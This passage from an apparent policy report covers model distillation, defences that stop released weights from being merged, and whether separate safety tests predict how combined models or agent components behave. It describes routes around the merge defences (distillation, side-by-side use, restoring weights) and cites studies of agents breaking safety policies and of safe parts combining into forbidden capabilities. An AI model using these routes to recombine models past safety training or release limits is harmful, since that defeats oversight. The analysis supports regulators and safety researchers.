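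### The loss with several teachers

At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Let q be the student's list of probabilities and p a teacher's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two lists are:

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]

The sum covers every token v and is zero only if the lists are identical. DeepSeek, in its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), writes the loss for n teachers as

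L = w₁D(q ‖ p₁) + w₂D(q ‖ p₂) + … + wₙD(q ‖ pₙ)

where wᵢ sets how strongly teacher i pulls the student.

If several teachers train the student on the same prompt, the student learns a compromise between them. Suppose a mathematics teacher gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while a coding teacher gives them 0.5 each. With equal weights, the loss is lowest when the student gives them 0.75 and 0.25. On a mathematics question, the student would presumably do better to copy the mathematics teacher.

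Developers therefore usually send each prompt to one teacher, chosen by subject, which amounts to setting that teacher's weight to 1 and the others to 0. Routing also keeps the teachers' total computation from growing with their number, because only one teacher reads each answer. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about distilling twelve specialists into one model with 250 billion parameters.

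### Who writes the training text

In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes answers, the builder usually discards the incorrect ones, and the student learns to reproduce the rest. The builder needs just the teacher's text, so this works even with a closed model available only through an interface, as when LLaVA's developers had GPT-4 write training examples. But the student practises continuing only text that the teacher wrote. If it makes a mistake in use, it has to continue from text that may be unlike anything in its training.

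On-policy distillation avoids this problem by having the student write the answer and the teacher grade it. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, give each token the student writes a score of

log p(token) − log q(token)

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. If the student in the example above gives both tokens a probability of 0.5, the mathematics teacher's score is +0.59 for the first and −1.61 for the second. Scoring every token gives the student much more information than reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and often gives one reward for a whole answer.

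The drawback is that the student has to write new answers throughout training. For tasks that use tools, it also needs a live environment to act in, as *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) notes. The builder needs the teacher's probabilities as well as its text, which normally means having its weights.

### AM-RADIO and FuseLLM

In an early vision example, Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2024) distilled three published networks into one image encoder in *AM-RADIO*. Different groups had trained these teachers for quite different jobs. Besides CLIP, they were SAM, which outlines objects, and DINOv2, which learns general image features without captions. Small output networks let the student imitate each teacher separately. According to the paper's abstract, the student surpassed the individual teachers and combined their distinctive abilities. Later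 versions, described in *RADSeg* (2025), added SigLIP as a fourth teacher and gave the student a separate summary token for each teacher, so one summary didn't have to suit all four.

The early language example, FuseLLM, used Llama 2, OpenLLaMA and MPT as teachers, three general models with different architectures and about 7 billion weights each. In *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models*, Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a second copy of Llama 2 as the student. For each training text, the student learned from whichever teacher had predicted that text best. Because the models split text into tokens differently, Wan and colleagues first matched their vocabularies by pairing tokens that differed by the fewest edits. Matching the teachers received only a tenth of the weight in the loss, and the rest went to ordinary text prediction.

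Training took 33 hours on eight A100s and used less than 0.1% as many tokens as Llama 2's original training.

| Model | Reasoning | Common sense | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA | 33.9 | 59.8 | 18.1 |
| MPT | 33.4 | 61.1 | 17.3 |
| Llama 2 | 39.7 | 63.8 | 14.6 |
| Llama 2, trained further on the same text without teachers | 40.4 | 63.9 | 14.8 |
| FuseLLM | 41.8 | 64.6 | 15.6 |
| Llama 2 with 13 billion weights | 47.9 | 66.3 | 18.8 |

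The teachers added about 1 point on each test beyond the gain from the extra text. FuseLLM was the best of the 7-billion-weight models at reasoning and common sense, but still worse at code than two of its teachers. A builder who could run the larger Llama 2 would have gotten better results by downloading it.

Wan and colleagues also trained three copies of Pythia, a small general model, one each on philosophy papers, medical research and patents, then distilled these specialists into one student. The student predicted text better on average than any specialist or a merge of their weights. But it kept 89% of the philosophy specialist's improvement over Pythia, 33% of the medical specialist's and 15% of the patent specialist's. The merge was better than the student on medicine and patents, so the student's average lead over the merge came entirely from philosophy.

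### How laboratories use specialists now

Several developers now use this approach to build their main models. They teach a base model to follow instructions, train separate copies of it on skills such as mathematics, coding and web search, and then distil the copies into one model.

DeepSeek trained specialist models for DeepSeek-V3.2 in six domains, from mathematics to web search, and also for writing and general questions. All the specialists started from the same base checkpoint (a saved version of the model), and most of their training was reinforcement learning. They then generated the training data for the final model. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that models trained on these data scored "only marginally below" the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning removed the gap. For DeepSeek-V4, the company replaced the later stage of mixed reinforcement learning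 with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiaomi, 2026) lists gains and losses on each test for a model with 309 billion weights. On tests where no specialist beat the student, the best teacher was an earlier version of the student.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
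| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (tool use) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 84.7 | 84.7 (itself) | 84.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 84.9 | 84.9 (itself) | 84.3 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |

The student came close to its teachers or beat them in mathematics, programming, software repair and tool use. Xiaomi by default combines the teachers' grades with rewards for correct answers, so the student may have beaten its teachers partly through reinforcement learning.

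The student learned much less from the web research teacher, gaining less than a third of that teacher's advantage. This teacher was the only one in the table trained by fine-tuning on written examples rather than by reinforcement learning. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model with 4 billion weights, which learned well from a finance teacher trained by reinforcement learning but struggled to learn from fine-tuned teachers for medicine and tool use. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already does, which keeps the teacher similar to the student, while fine-tuning on written examples can make it less similar.

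Creative writing got worse even though the student's earlier version was available as a teacher. Such a decline is a known risk of distillation from new teachers. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), NVIDIA also uses an earlier checkpoint as a teacher for Nemotron 3 Ultra, to protect areas that no specialist covers.

### Comparing distillation with simpler methods

Ma and colleagues, several of them at Xiaomi, ran a controlled comparison on a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used one checkpoint to train specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software repair, then tried several ways to combine the three skills in one model. The table shows the percentage of each specialist's improvement over that checkpoint that the combined model achieved.

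| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 91 | 95 | 95 | 94 |
| Reinforcement learning on all three together | 89 | 91 | 84 | 88 |
| Task arithmetic | 73 | 100 | 84 | 86 |
| Off-policy distillation | 81 | 101 | 65 | 82 |
| Reinforcement learning on one after another | 57 | 98 | 78 | 78 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 40 | 33 | 25 | 33 |

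On-policy distillation gave the most even result, but task arithmetic, a merging method that needs no training, reached 86% when the builder chose the scaling well. For specialists that share a base, distillation therefore took more effort than merging and improved on it only modestly.

Other results make even that improvement uncertain. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned off-policy distillation matched the on-policy method and merging recovered most of the gains. *Branch and Consolidate* cites work by Xie and colleagues in which off-policy training could recover most of the gain if the specialists stayed close to the student.

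*Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) reports weaker results. In Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, a student with several teachers did no better than one taught by the best single specialist, and it gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. Scores from the instruction-following teacher varied several times as much as those from the mathematics teacher and so dominated the training. The paper proposes rescaling each subject's scores, and most of the benefit came from scaling down the instruction-following teacher's scores.

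### What a builder needs instead of matching parts

The loss compares only outputs, so the number and design of a teacher's layers don't matter. But the builder needs several other things, first of all a teacher whose outputs the student can learn from. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger model that was considerably better at mathematics but was not derived from the student's checkpoint. With the original specialist, the student's average on two mathematics competitions had risen from 50.0% to 58.4%. With the stronger teacher, it fell to 48.6%, and to 0.7% under a second version of the loss.

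At the start of training, the student's divergence from the outside teacher was about five times its divergence from the original specialist. The outside teacher assigned low probability to much of the student's writing, so most of its feedback was negative. Ma and colleagues kept all other settings the same, and a builder might find better ones. A builder could also start by training the student on the outside teacher's written answers. Ma and colleagues did something similar when they used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to generate the student's early instruction-following data. Distillation across model families is therefore possible, but it takes more than downloading the strongest available teachers and using them to score the student's output.

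The inputs matter too, because the student learns only from those the builder runs through the teachers. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat AM-RADIO's procedure with CLIP and DINOv2 as teachers and only ImageNet-1k, a standard set of labelled photographs, as input. The resulting encoder generalised poorly to other kinds of image, even though both teachers had learned from much broader data. Wan and colleagues similarly suspected that FuseLLM stayed weak at code partly because code made up only about 8% of its training text.

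The student also has to be capable already, and this requirement matters most for reassembly. MiMo-V2-Flash scored 84.7% on MMLU-Pro before distillation and 84.9% afterwards. Its broad knowledge came from pretraining on 27 trillion tokens, and the specialists improved particular skills. A builder who starts with an untrained student would have to supply that broad knowledge through distillation, which would take far more text and computing power than the final stage of these projects.

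Distilling into a capable student can take little compute, as FuseLLM's 264 chip-hours suggest. Making the specialists takes much more. DeepSeek used more than 10% as much compute for all of V3.2's post-training, including the specialists, as for its pretraining. Someone who downloads finished specialists doesn't have to repeat that training, and the EU's count of training compute also excludes the compute used to train the teachers.

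### Whether the teachers were ever narrow

A distilled student's high scores are good evidence of reassembly only if its teachers lacked general ability, and few of these experiments used such teachers.

| Model | Teachers | Where the teachers came from |
|---|---|---|
| AM-RADIO | Three vision models | Separate training for different purposes |
| FuseLLM, main test | Three general language models | Separate training |
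| FuseLLM, specialist test | Philosophy, medicine and patents | One general base |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Eight kinds of specialist | One general base |
| Ma and colleagues' Qwen3 test | Mathematics, instructions and software | One general checkpoint |

AM-RADIO comes closest to building from models that were always narrow. It produced a more versatile image encoder, but the encoder still couldn't answer questions without a language model attached. FuseLLM's main teachers were independent, but each was already general. In the other experiments, the language specialists got their breadth from a base model, and the student got the same breadth directly. These experiments show that a developer can recombine skills after training them separately, but they are weak evidence that teachers without general ability could produce a general model.

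Ma and colleagues also measured each skill only on its own tests, so their results show that the student retained the specialists' skills but not whether it could combine them. Routing gives the student no obvious practice at combining skills, because a prompt that needs two specialists still goes to only one.

A model that was narrow from the start would probably also make a poor grader. A protein model, for example, can't grade an answer that reasons about proteins in ordinary English. A builder could turn its predictions into training examples for a student, but the student would already have to be general.

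As with merging, specialists that a developer derives from a withheld general model are a greater concern, because one of them, or a merge of several, can serve as the student. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* includes both among the starting points it compares. The teachers and student would then share an origin, the condition under which distillation has worked best. If the builder instead trained an unrelated public model on the specialists' written answers, the result would contain none of their weights, and comparing the files would not reveal the source of its new skills.

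## Releasing models that resist merging

A developer can alter a model before publishing it so that it works normally alone but gives useless results once someone merges its weights with another model's. Most research on this aims to protect intellectual property. In *Disrupting Model Merging*, Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025) imagine a company that publishes a fine-tuned model under licence and a "free-rider" who adds its skills to another model at almost no cost. A release policy might use such a defence to stop people from combining published fine-tunes into a more capable model, but the paper's experiments did not test that use.

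*Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing the policy question. It describes a "governance gap", in which users recombine released weights into mixtures that escape safety training or licence terms. But its experiments also measure ordinary skills, such as recognising traffic signs.

### Rewriting weights without changing the output

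Suppose a model multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 2 and 3 multiply the input by 6. Weights of 20 and 0.3 do too, so the two versions give the same outputs. Averaging the two versions position by position gives weights of 11 and 1.65, which multiply the input by 18.15, about three times the right amount.

Attention layers contain many such pairs. The layer multiplies each token's features by query weights, W_Q, and by key weights, W_K. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much information passes between them. These attention scores depend on the weights only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. A developer can therefore choose any invertible matrix R, multiply the query weights by R and multiply the key weights by its inverse transpose:

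(W_Q R)(W_K (R⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q R R⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

The scores stay the same. The value and output weights, which carry the information itself, form a second pair that the developer can rewrite in the same way.

Wei and colleagues' method, PaRaMS, uses the simplest kind of R, a diagonal matrix that rescales each dimension by a random factor. It also reorders the hidden units in the feed-forward blocks, choosing the order that puts the weights furthest from the base model's. Averaging copies whose units are in different orders can destroy a function that both copies perform, as with the two-unit network that computes an absolute value.

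*Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MergeLock, which changes only the attention layers but uses a more general R. Every layer and attention head has its own R, which combines a random transformation, a reordering and a rescaling. In a CLIP model fine-tuned to classify scenes, the query and key weights were an average distance of 0.3 from the base model's. PaRaMS increased this to 20.1 and MergeLock to 270.3. Song and Zheng's limit on the extra loss from averaging grows with the square of the distance, so MergeLock's 900-fold increase raises the limit about 800,000-fold, and it no longer guarantees that the extra loss will be small.

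The developer can keep MergeLock's matrices as a secret key and share them with approved users, who can then restore the original weights and merge as usual. A release rule could give vetted researchers the key and the public only a locked copy. However, any of those researchers could publish the unlocked weights.

### Building resistance into training

MergeGuard, from Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, accepts a small change in the model's behaviour. Its first stage fine-tunes the model with a penalty on large weights:

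L = L_task + α Σ ‖θ⁽ˡ⁾‖²

Here θ⁽ˡ⁾ is the set of weights in layer l. The penalty is supposed to spread what the model has learned across many weights instead of concentrating it in a few. The second stage finds the layers that matter most to accuracy and leaves them alone. In the other layers, it subtracts part of the task vector, τ′:

θ̂ = θ′ − β M ⊙ τ′

The mask M is 1 for each weight to be changed and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication. Chen and colleagues set β to 1, which resets the selected weights to their values in the base model. They select the most important tenth of the weights in the layers that the method changes. The model should still work on its own after this reset because its other weights also contribute to its abilities, but merging then dilutes or disrupts those other weights too.

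Jang and colleagues' method, TRAP², trains a fine-tuned update to work only at full strength. If ΔW is the update and s is the strength at which someone applies it, training minimises

J = L(W₀ + ΔW) − λ E[w(s) L(W₀ + sΔW)]

The first term rewards good performance at s = 1. The second rewards bad performance at other strengths, sampled at random during training. λ balances the two terms, and w(s) = 1/s compensates for the weak training signal at low strengths. Averaging eight updates applies each at a strength of 1/8, where TRAP² has trained the update to perform badly.

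This works for adapters as well as full models. PaRaMS and MergeLock are poorly suited to adapters because their paired changes cancel only when applied to the complete weights, W₀ + BA. An adapter file contains only B and A, and users supply their own unaltered W₀. When Jang and colleagues applied MergeLock to adapters for the smaller CLIP model, average accuracy fell from 88.1% to 6.3% before any merging. PaRaMS left accuracy at 87.6% but did almost nothing to hinder merging. Wei and colleagues had found a moderate effect on merged adapters for Llama 2, so the result may depend on how builders combine the adapters.

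### How much accuracy a merge loses

The table shows the percent accuracy each team reported for task arithmetic or its adapter version. The smaller CLIP model is ViT-B/32, and the larger is ViT-L/14. MergeLock's figures are averaged over the pairwise merges, and those for MergeGuard and TRAP² over eight tasks.

| Defence | Models merged | Alone, before | Alone, after | Ordinary merge | Protected merge |
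|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaRaMS | Llama 2, recognising emotions | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.6 | 21.4 |
| PaRaMS | The same, as adapters | 99.8 | 99.8 | 96.1 | 52.7 |
| MergeLock | Smaller CLIP, in pairs | – | No change | 85.1 | 5.7 |
| MergeGuard | Larger CLIP | 94.1 | 92.4 | 84.5 | 40.3 |
| TRAP² | Smaller CLIP, as adapters | 88.1 | 88.1 | 48.3 | 23.1 |
| TRAP² | Smaller CLIP, full models | 87.6 | 87.4 | 50.0 | 28.5 |

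MergeGuard's results vary widely around the average, from 11.4% on handwritten digits to 56.5% on one set of satellite images. Chen and colleagues also tried plain averaging, TIES and AdaMerging, which sets the merging weights using unlabelled examples. AdaMerging preserved the most, with an average of 44.2%. But the original CLIP averages 65.1% on these tasks without any fine-tuning, so a builder using any of the four methods would on average have done better with the base model.

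TRAP² had less to prevent on the smaller CLIP, where the ordinary adapter merge scored only 5.8 points above the base model's 42.5%. The larger CLIP is a better test because its best ordinary merge scored 74.6%, compared with 60.6% for the base model. TRAP² reduced that score to 39.4%. The defence also worked on ConvNeXt, a vision network without the attention layers that PaRaMS and MergeLock alter.

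There is less evidence on language models. Chen and colleagues report that MergeGuard cut a merged Mistral model's score on school mathematics from 75.7% to zero, and a merged Gemma 2 model's score on programming from 64.0% to 21.3%. Jang and colleagues tested mathematics adapters for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and found that mixing a protected adapter with an ordinary one sharply reduced accuracy over a wide range of proportions. These models are all much smaller than the ones that release tiers are mainly meant to restrict.

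The teams also disagree about PaRaMS. Chen and colleagues measured an average of 63.4% for merges protected by PaRaMS, which makes MergeGuard look much stronger. In *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used the same CLIP model and merging method and measured 6.1% for PaRaMS, 4.3% for MergeLock and 43.4% for MergeGuard. The two teams' figures for unprotected merges almost match, so the difference probably comes from how Chen and colleagues implemented PaRaMS. PaRaMS and MergeLock therefore seem better than MergeGuard at spoiling a casual merge.

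Guo and colleagues found that a determined person could modify the models to largely restore the performance of merged models under PaRaMS and MergeLock, and partly restore it under MergeGuard. A regulator could reasonably treat these three defences as obstacles to careless copying, but shouldn't assume that protected fine-tunes can't be merged.

### Routes that stay open

All four defences interfere with arithmetic on a model's weights but keep the model useful on its own. They therefore don't prevent several other ways of combining components, which require only a useful model.

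| Route | PaRaMS and MergeLock | MergeGuard | TRAP² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging full models | Disrupted | Disrupted unevenly | Disrupted |
| Merging adapters | Unreliable or unsuitable | Outside its scope | Disrupted |
| Adding an encoder through a connector | Open | Open | Open |
| Distillation | Open | Open | Open |
| Using several models side by side | Open | Open | Open |

PaRaMS and MergeLock change the calculation inside a block but not its output. The features passing between layers stay the same, so even a connector trained for the original model should work with the protected copy. With MergeGuard or TRAP², a builder could train a new connector in the usual way.

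Using models side by side is simpler still, and in Lu and colleagues' Llama 2 experiment it worked as well on average as merging. Blocking such a merge would mostly force the builder to store and run two models instead of one. The defences' effect on combining expert modules is harder to judge. Some methods average the models' attention weights, which these defences could disrupt, but others keep the necessary parts separate.

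Wei and colleagues expect distillation to get round every defence that preserves a model's standalone performance. They consider it impractical because it costs more than fine-tuning a new model, and Chen and colleagues also assume a free-rider who won't pay for it. That assumption is reasonable for commercial copying, which appeals mainly because of its low cost. Release policy has to account for people who will pay more, as long as the cost stays well below that of training a general model. Fine-tuning a new specialist also requires suitable training data. If the published specialist was trained on secret data, its answers may be the best available substitute for that data.

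A defence also protects only the models developers apply it to. Builders can merge an older or rival model instead of a protected one, and nobody can add protection to copies people have already downloaded. If many similar fine-tunes are public, protecting one more will make little difference.

The defences could be more useful to a developer who withholds a general base model but publishes narrow fine-tunes of it. Ordinary averaging of those fine-tunes would produce weights closer to the base. Rewriting each fine-tune with different random matrices should prevent this, but using the same matrices for all of them would leave them compatible. These experiments assume a public base model, so they don't test this case directly. Even if the protection held, each fine-tune would keep whatever general ability survived its training, and a builder could use it without merging anything.

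### The cost to legitimate reuse

Protecting a model usually lowers its own performance only slightly. In principle, PaRaMS and MergeLock preserve its output exactly. Chen and colleagues claim a loss of less than 1.5% for MergeGuard, but in their results for the larger CLIP, the average loss is 1.8 points, and the loss is more than 4 on cars and satellite images. Guo and colleagues measured an average loss of 2.5 points on the smaller CLIP, with a loss of almost 11 on scenes.

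Each training step takes 1.72 times as long with TRAP², though it reached the same accuracy in less total time on five of eight tasks. Developers also have to tune λ separately for each dataset.

People who want to adapt the model may lose more. A TRAP² adapter is designed to fail when a user changes its strength, but that change is sometimes sensible, as it was in *LatentSkill*'s household game. An existing adapter for the base model might also malfunction on a fine-tune protected by MergeLock, because the adapter was built for the original arrangement of query and key weights.

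Further fine-tuning could also become harder. In the example with two weights, a small step of plain gradient descent changes their product in proportion to the sum of their squares, which is 2² + 3² = 13 for the original and 20² + 0.3² ≈ 400 for the rewritten version. A step size that suits the original could therefore be about thirty times too large for the rewritten version. More sophisticated training methods would reduce the difference, but users might still have to find new settings for a model that looks unchanged.

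Protected models can also damage other people's work. In one test by Wei and colleagues, an ordinary merge of a car classifier and a satellite-image classifier scored 94.2% on the satellite images. When they protected only the car classifier, that score fell to 2.1%. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use such protection to disrupt other people's merges, and recommend a label warning that the model is meant for standalone use. A label would save honest users some effort, but they still couldn't merge the model.

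A rule requiring these defences for every fine-tune would hurt hobbyists and small laboratories most, because they merge models when they can't afford much training. Better-funded builders could switch to distillation. The safety benefit would probably be small too, since Hitit and colleagues gained little by merging public fine-tunes. The case for requiring the defences is stronger for fine-tunes of a withheld base model, where the developer might otherwise publish nothing and users would benefit even from a copy that resists merging. But the regulator should first establish that the fine-tunes are safe enough to publish without the defences, because the defences may fail and people could still use other routes to the same capability, such as distillation.

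## Whether tests of the parts can predict the whole

Determined builders can get round the defences against merging, so before approving a release a regulator would want to know what the model could do in combination with others. The easiest evidence to get is the test results that developers already have for each part. Those results are less informative about a combination than they seem, partly because they don't show whether two parts fail on the same tasks.

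### Two components that each fail 30% of the time

Suppose two models each fail 30 out of 100 tasks, and their test reports give only those totals. The share of tasks that both models fail could be anywhere from 0%, if they fail on different tasks, to 30%, if they fail on the same ones. Multiplying the two failure rates gives 9%, but this is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one model's failure on a task doesn't change the probability that the other fails on it.

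For failure rates p₁ and p₂, the limits are

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The mathematician Maurice Fréchet published bounds of this kind in 1951. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies them to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands. Without information about how the failures depend on each other, every value in the range remains possible, and more tests of each part alone won't narrow the range.

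| Outcome | Lowest | If independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0% | 9% | 30% |
| At least one fails | 30% | 51% | 60% |
| Both succeed | 40% | 49% | 70% |

The last row matters most for release rules. If a dangerous task has two steps and each model can do a different one 70% of the time, the pair might complete the task 40% or 70% of the time.

More detailed records help narrow down how often both models fail the same task. Suppose half the tasks are hard, and each model fails 60% of the hard tasks and none of the easy ones. Each still fails 30% overall, but both must fail at least 20% of the hard tasks, so they fail together on between 10% and 30% of all tasks. If their failures are independent among the hard tasks, the figure is 18%, twice the simple estimate of 9%.

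Zhao and colleagues found this kind of dependence in an experiment with two copies of one agent. The first copy worked on a task for up to 7 steps, and the second took over its files for up to 8 more. Over 1,600 runs, the first broke the test's safety policy in 16.9% of runs and the second in 11.5%. If these failures were independent, both copies would break the policy in about 1.95% of runs, but both did in 8.5%, over four times as many. Using only the separate records for each copy, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0 to 11.5%, a correct range but too wide to be much use. Recording how risky each task was raised the lower limit to 3.1%.

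Copies of one model can share nearly all their failures. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 18,000 trials in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were the same Mistral model, they failed together in 90% of the trials in which either failed. If two models each failed in 30% of trials, that much overlap would mean both failed in 28.4% of trials, close to the 30% maximum. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the overlap. Fine-tunes of one base model probably fall between these two cases, although the experiment did not test them.

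With more components, the range soon becomes too wide to be useful. If m components each succeed with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is only guaranteed to be at least

max(0, 1 − m(1 − p))

If four components each succeed 75% of the time, the guaranteed success rate of the whole system is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrowed the range of possible success rates for a four-stage system by measuring how often its components succeeded together. Increasing the number of measurements from 10 to 14 raised the guaranteed success rate from 24.6% to 41.2%. But this required running the components together, which separate test records were supposed to make unnecessary.

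### When a component behaves differently in combination

The bounds also assume that a component responds to a given situation the same way alone and in combination. Zhao and colleagues show that if it doesn't, testing the component alone can't establish any limit on what it does in the combination.

Even if a component's responses stay the same, the combination may put it in new situations. If 20% of the situations it meets in the combination never came up in its own tests, its failure rate is uncertain by 20 percentage points. In the experiment with two agents, the second agent broke the policy in 17.8% of runs when it started with a clean set of files, but in only 11.5% when it took over from the first, so testing it alone overstated the risk. Starting it from a saved copy of the first agent's files gave a much better prediction, about 11.8%.

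How badly these assumptions fail depends on how a builder joins the parts. Models used side by side stay intact, so their separate tests remain fairly informative. A language model with a new vision encoder receives image features that its text-only tests never included, so it is untested on questions about images. Merging combines the original networks into a new one, which may not respond as either of them did.

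Safe parts can also make an unsafe whole for a simple logical reason. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) considers two agents that are each safe alone but together have the two capabilities needed for a forbidden one. Spera reports that a provisional patent covers the paper's methods, and acknowledges that the example is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have long known of similar effects. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different formal model. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found experimentally that models judged safe individually can enable misuse together.

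### How often safe parts combine badly

The proofs show that such failures are possible but not how common they are. Two studies from 2026 counted them, though in agent skills and software components rather than merged weights.

An agent skill is a bundle of instructions and scripts that lets an AI assistant do something new, such as search a user's files. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. They used text patterns to label each skill with up to eight capabilities, and listed ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data over a network. On their own, 651 of the skills contained no forbidden combination. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of these 651 skills, 22.25% contained at least one.

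Most of these warnings were false alarms. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 200 and estimated that about 18% of all warnings were real risks, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 27%. With some further assumptions, they estimated that about 4% of all pairs are risky. They also assumed that an assistant can use all its installed skills in the same session, which some systems prevent.

Wang and colleagues got these warnings without running any of the pairs, by combining the lists of capabilities for the two skills in each pair. So separate records can give some warning about a combination if they describe what each part can do. A record containing only "passed" omits that information. Model weights are harder to describe this way, since nobody can read a reliable list of capabilities from the file.

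In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of updates to the software around one fixed language model, including its memory, instructions and tools. In their example, one update gives Bob access to a group's bank accounts and another adds an account to the group. Each update is harmless alone, but together they let Bob access an account he shouldn't.

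For each pair of updates, they tested the original system, each update alone and both together. They counted a pair as eligible only if the first three versions were safe and still did their job. For triples, all seven smaller versions (the original, the three single updates and the three pairs) had to pass.

| Test set | Eligible pairs | Unsafe pairs | Eligible triples | Unsafe triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
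| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | – | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

The 18 unsafe triples are the most troubling result, because testing every component and every pair would not have caught any of them. The rates don't apply to other systems. They differ about tenfold between test sets, partly because Agent Security Bench covers a broader mix of tasks, and all the experiments used the same language model.

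For merged weights, the evidence is mixed. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) cites work by Hammoud and colleagues in which naively merging skill models into a safety-trained model made it less safe. But *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that blending instruction-tuned models with their own base models hardly changed their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge. One Qwen model stayed between 60% and 62% across all blends. This was an easy case, because a base model and its fine-tune presumably contain much the same knowledge. Hitit and colleagues merged a more varied set of public fine-tunes, and the merged models' average scores stayed close to those of the best single model. Tests of the separate models may therefore predict a merged model's general knowledge better than how often it refuses harmful requests.

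### The number of combinations

If separate tests can't settle the question, the obvious alternative is to test the combinations. For n artifacts, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. With 1,000 artifacts, this gives

- 499,500 pairs
- 166,167,000 triples

If each test took one hour on one chip, 1,000 chips could test every pair of 1,000 published artifacts in three weeks, but testing every triple would take 19 years. One more artifact would add 1,000 pairs and 499,500 triples. These times assume one test per combination, but a builder can join the same parts in many ways, and the first attempt is seldom the best.

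Testing a whole collection at once can show that every smaller set is safe if, as in Spera's model, adding a capability never removes another. This works for lists of capabilities, but a large public collection would almost certainly fail the test, and the regulator would still have to find out which parts were responsible. It doesn't work for merging, where adding a model can make the result worse, so a weak merge of twelve models doesn't show that every merge of two of them is weak.

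### Compatibility

Many combinations can't work, or at least not easily. Merging, for example, usually needs models with a common base. If 1,000 fine-tunes came in equal numbers from 20 base models, only 24,500 pairs (about 5% of the total) and 392,000 triples would share a base. Many builders use the same few popular bases, so this requirement rules out fewer combinations than the example suggests. If 500 of the fine-tunes came from one base, they alone would make 124,750 pairs.

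Sorting artifacts by function also reduces the number of combinations to test. A collection of 100 encoders, 100 language models and 100 adapters contains about 4.5 million pairs and triples, but only about 1 million if a builder uses at most one of each kind. Two models that can't be merged may still work well by another method, such as running side by side or serving as teachers for the same student.

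Measurements of compatible models can suggest which pairs to test first. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on 20 image tasks and merged the resulting models in all 190 pairs. Before merging, they compared each pair using 28 measures, such as the angle between the task vectors. Weighted combinations of these measures correlated at 0.45 to 0.70 with how much accuracy the merged model kept, so they accounted for 20% to 49% of the variation. That is enough to rank pairs but not to declare any of them safe, especially since the measures only predict how well a merged model keeps its existing skills, not whether it gains new ones.

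Zhang and colleagues' system predicts which software components are likely to interact and checks only those combinations. It checked 20% to 34% of the agent's actions and missed 3 of the 43 unsafe pairs, compared with 1 when checking every action. But the system has to monitor all the components as they run, and a regulator can't see what people have installed alongside a model they downloaded.

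### Popularity

Few artifacts attract many users. Wang and colleagues examined 62 skills that would each complete one forbidden combination with a popular note-taking skill. Only 5 had at least 50 installations, and the top three accounted for 44% of the total. Testing the most popular of these skills first would therefore cover much of what ordinary users are likely to install.

An artifact's popularity is a sensible guide to accidental risks but a poor guide to what a competent builder could make, because someone who wants a particular capability can choose an artifact that almost nobody else has downloaded. Popularity can also change quickly after release.

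### Standard partner models

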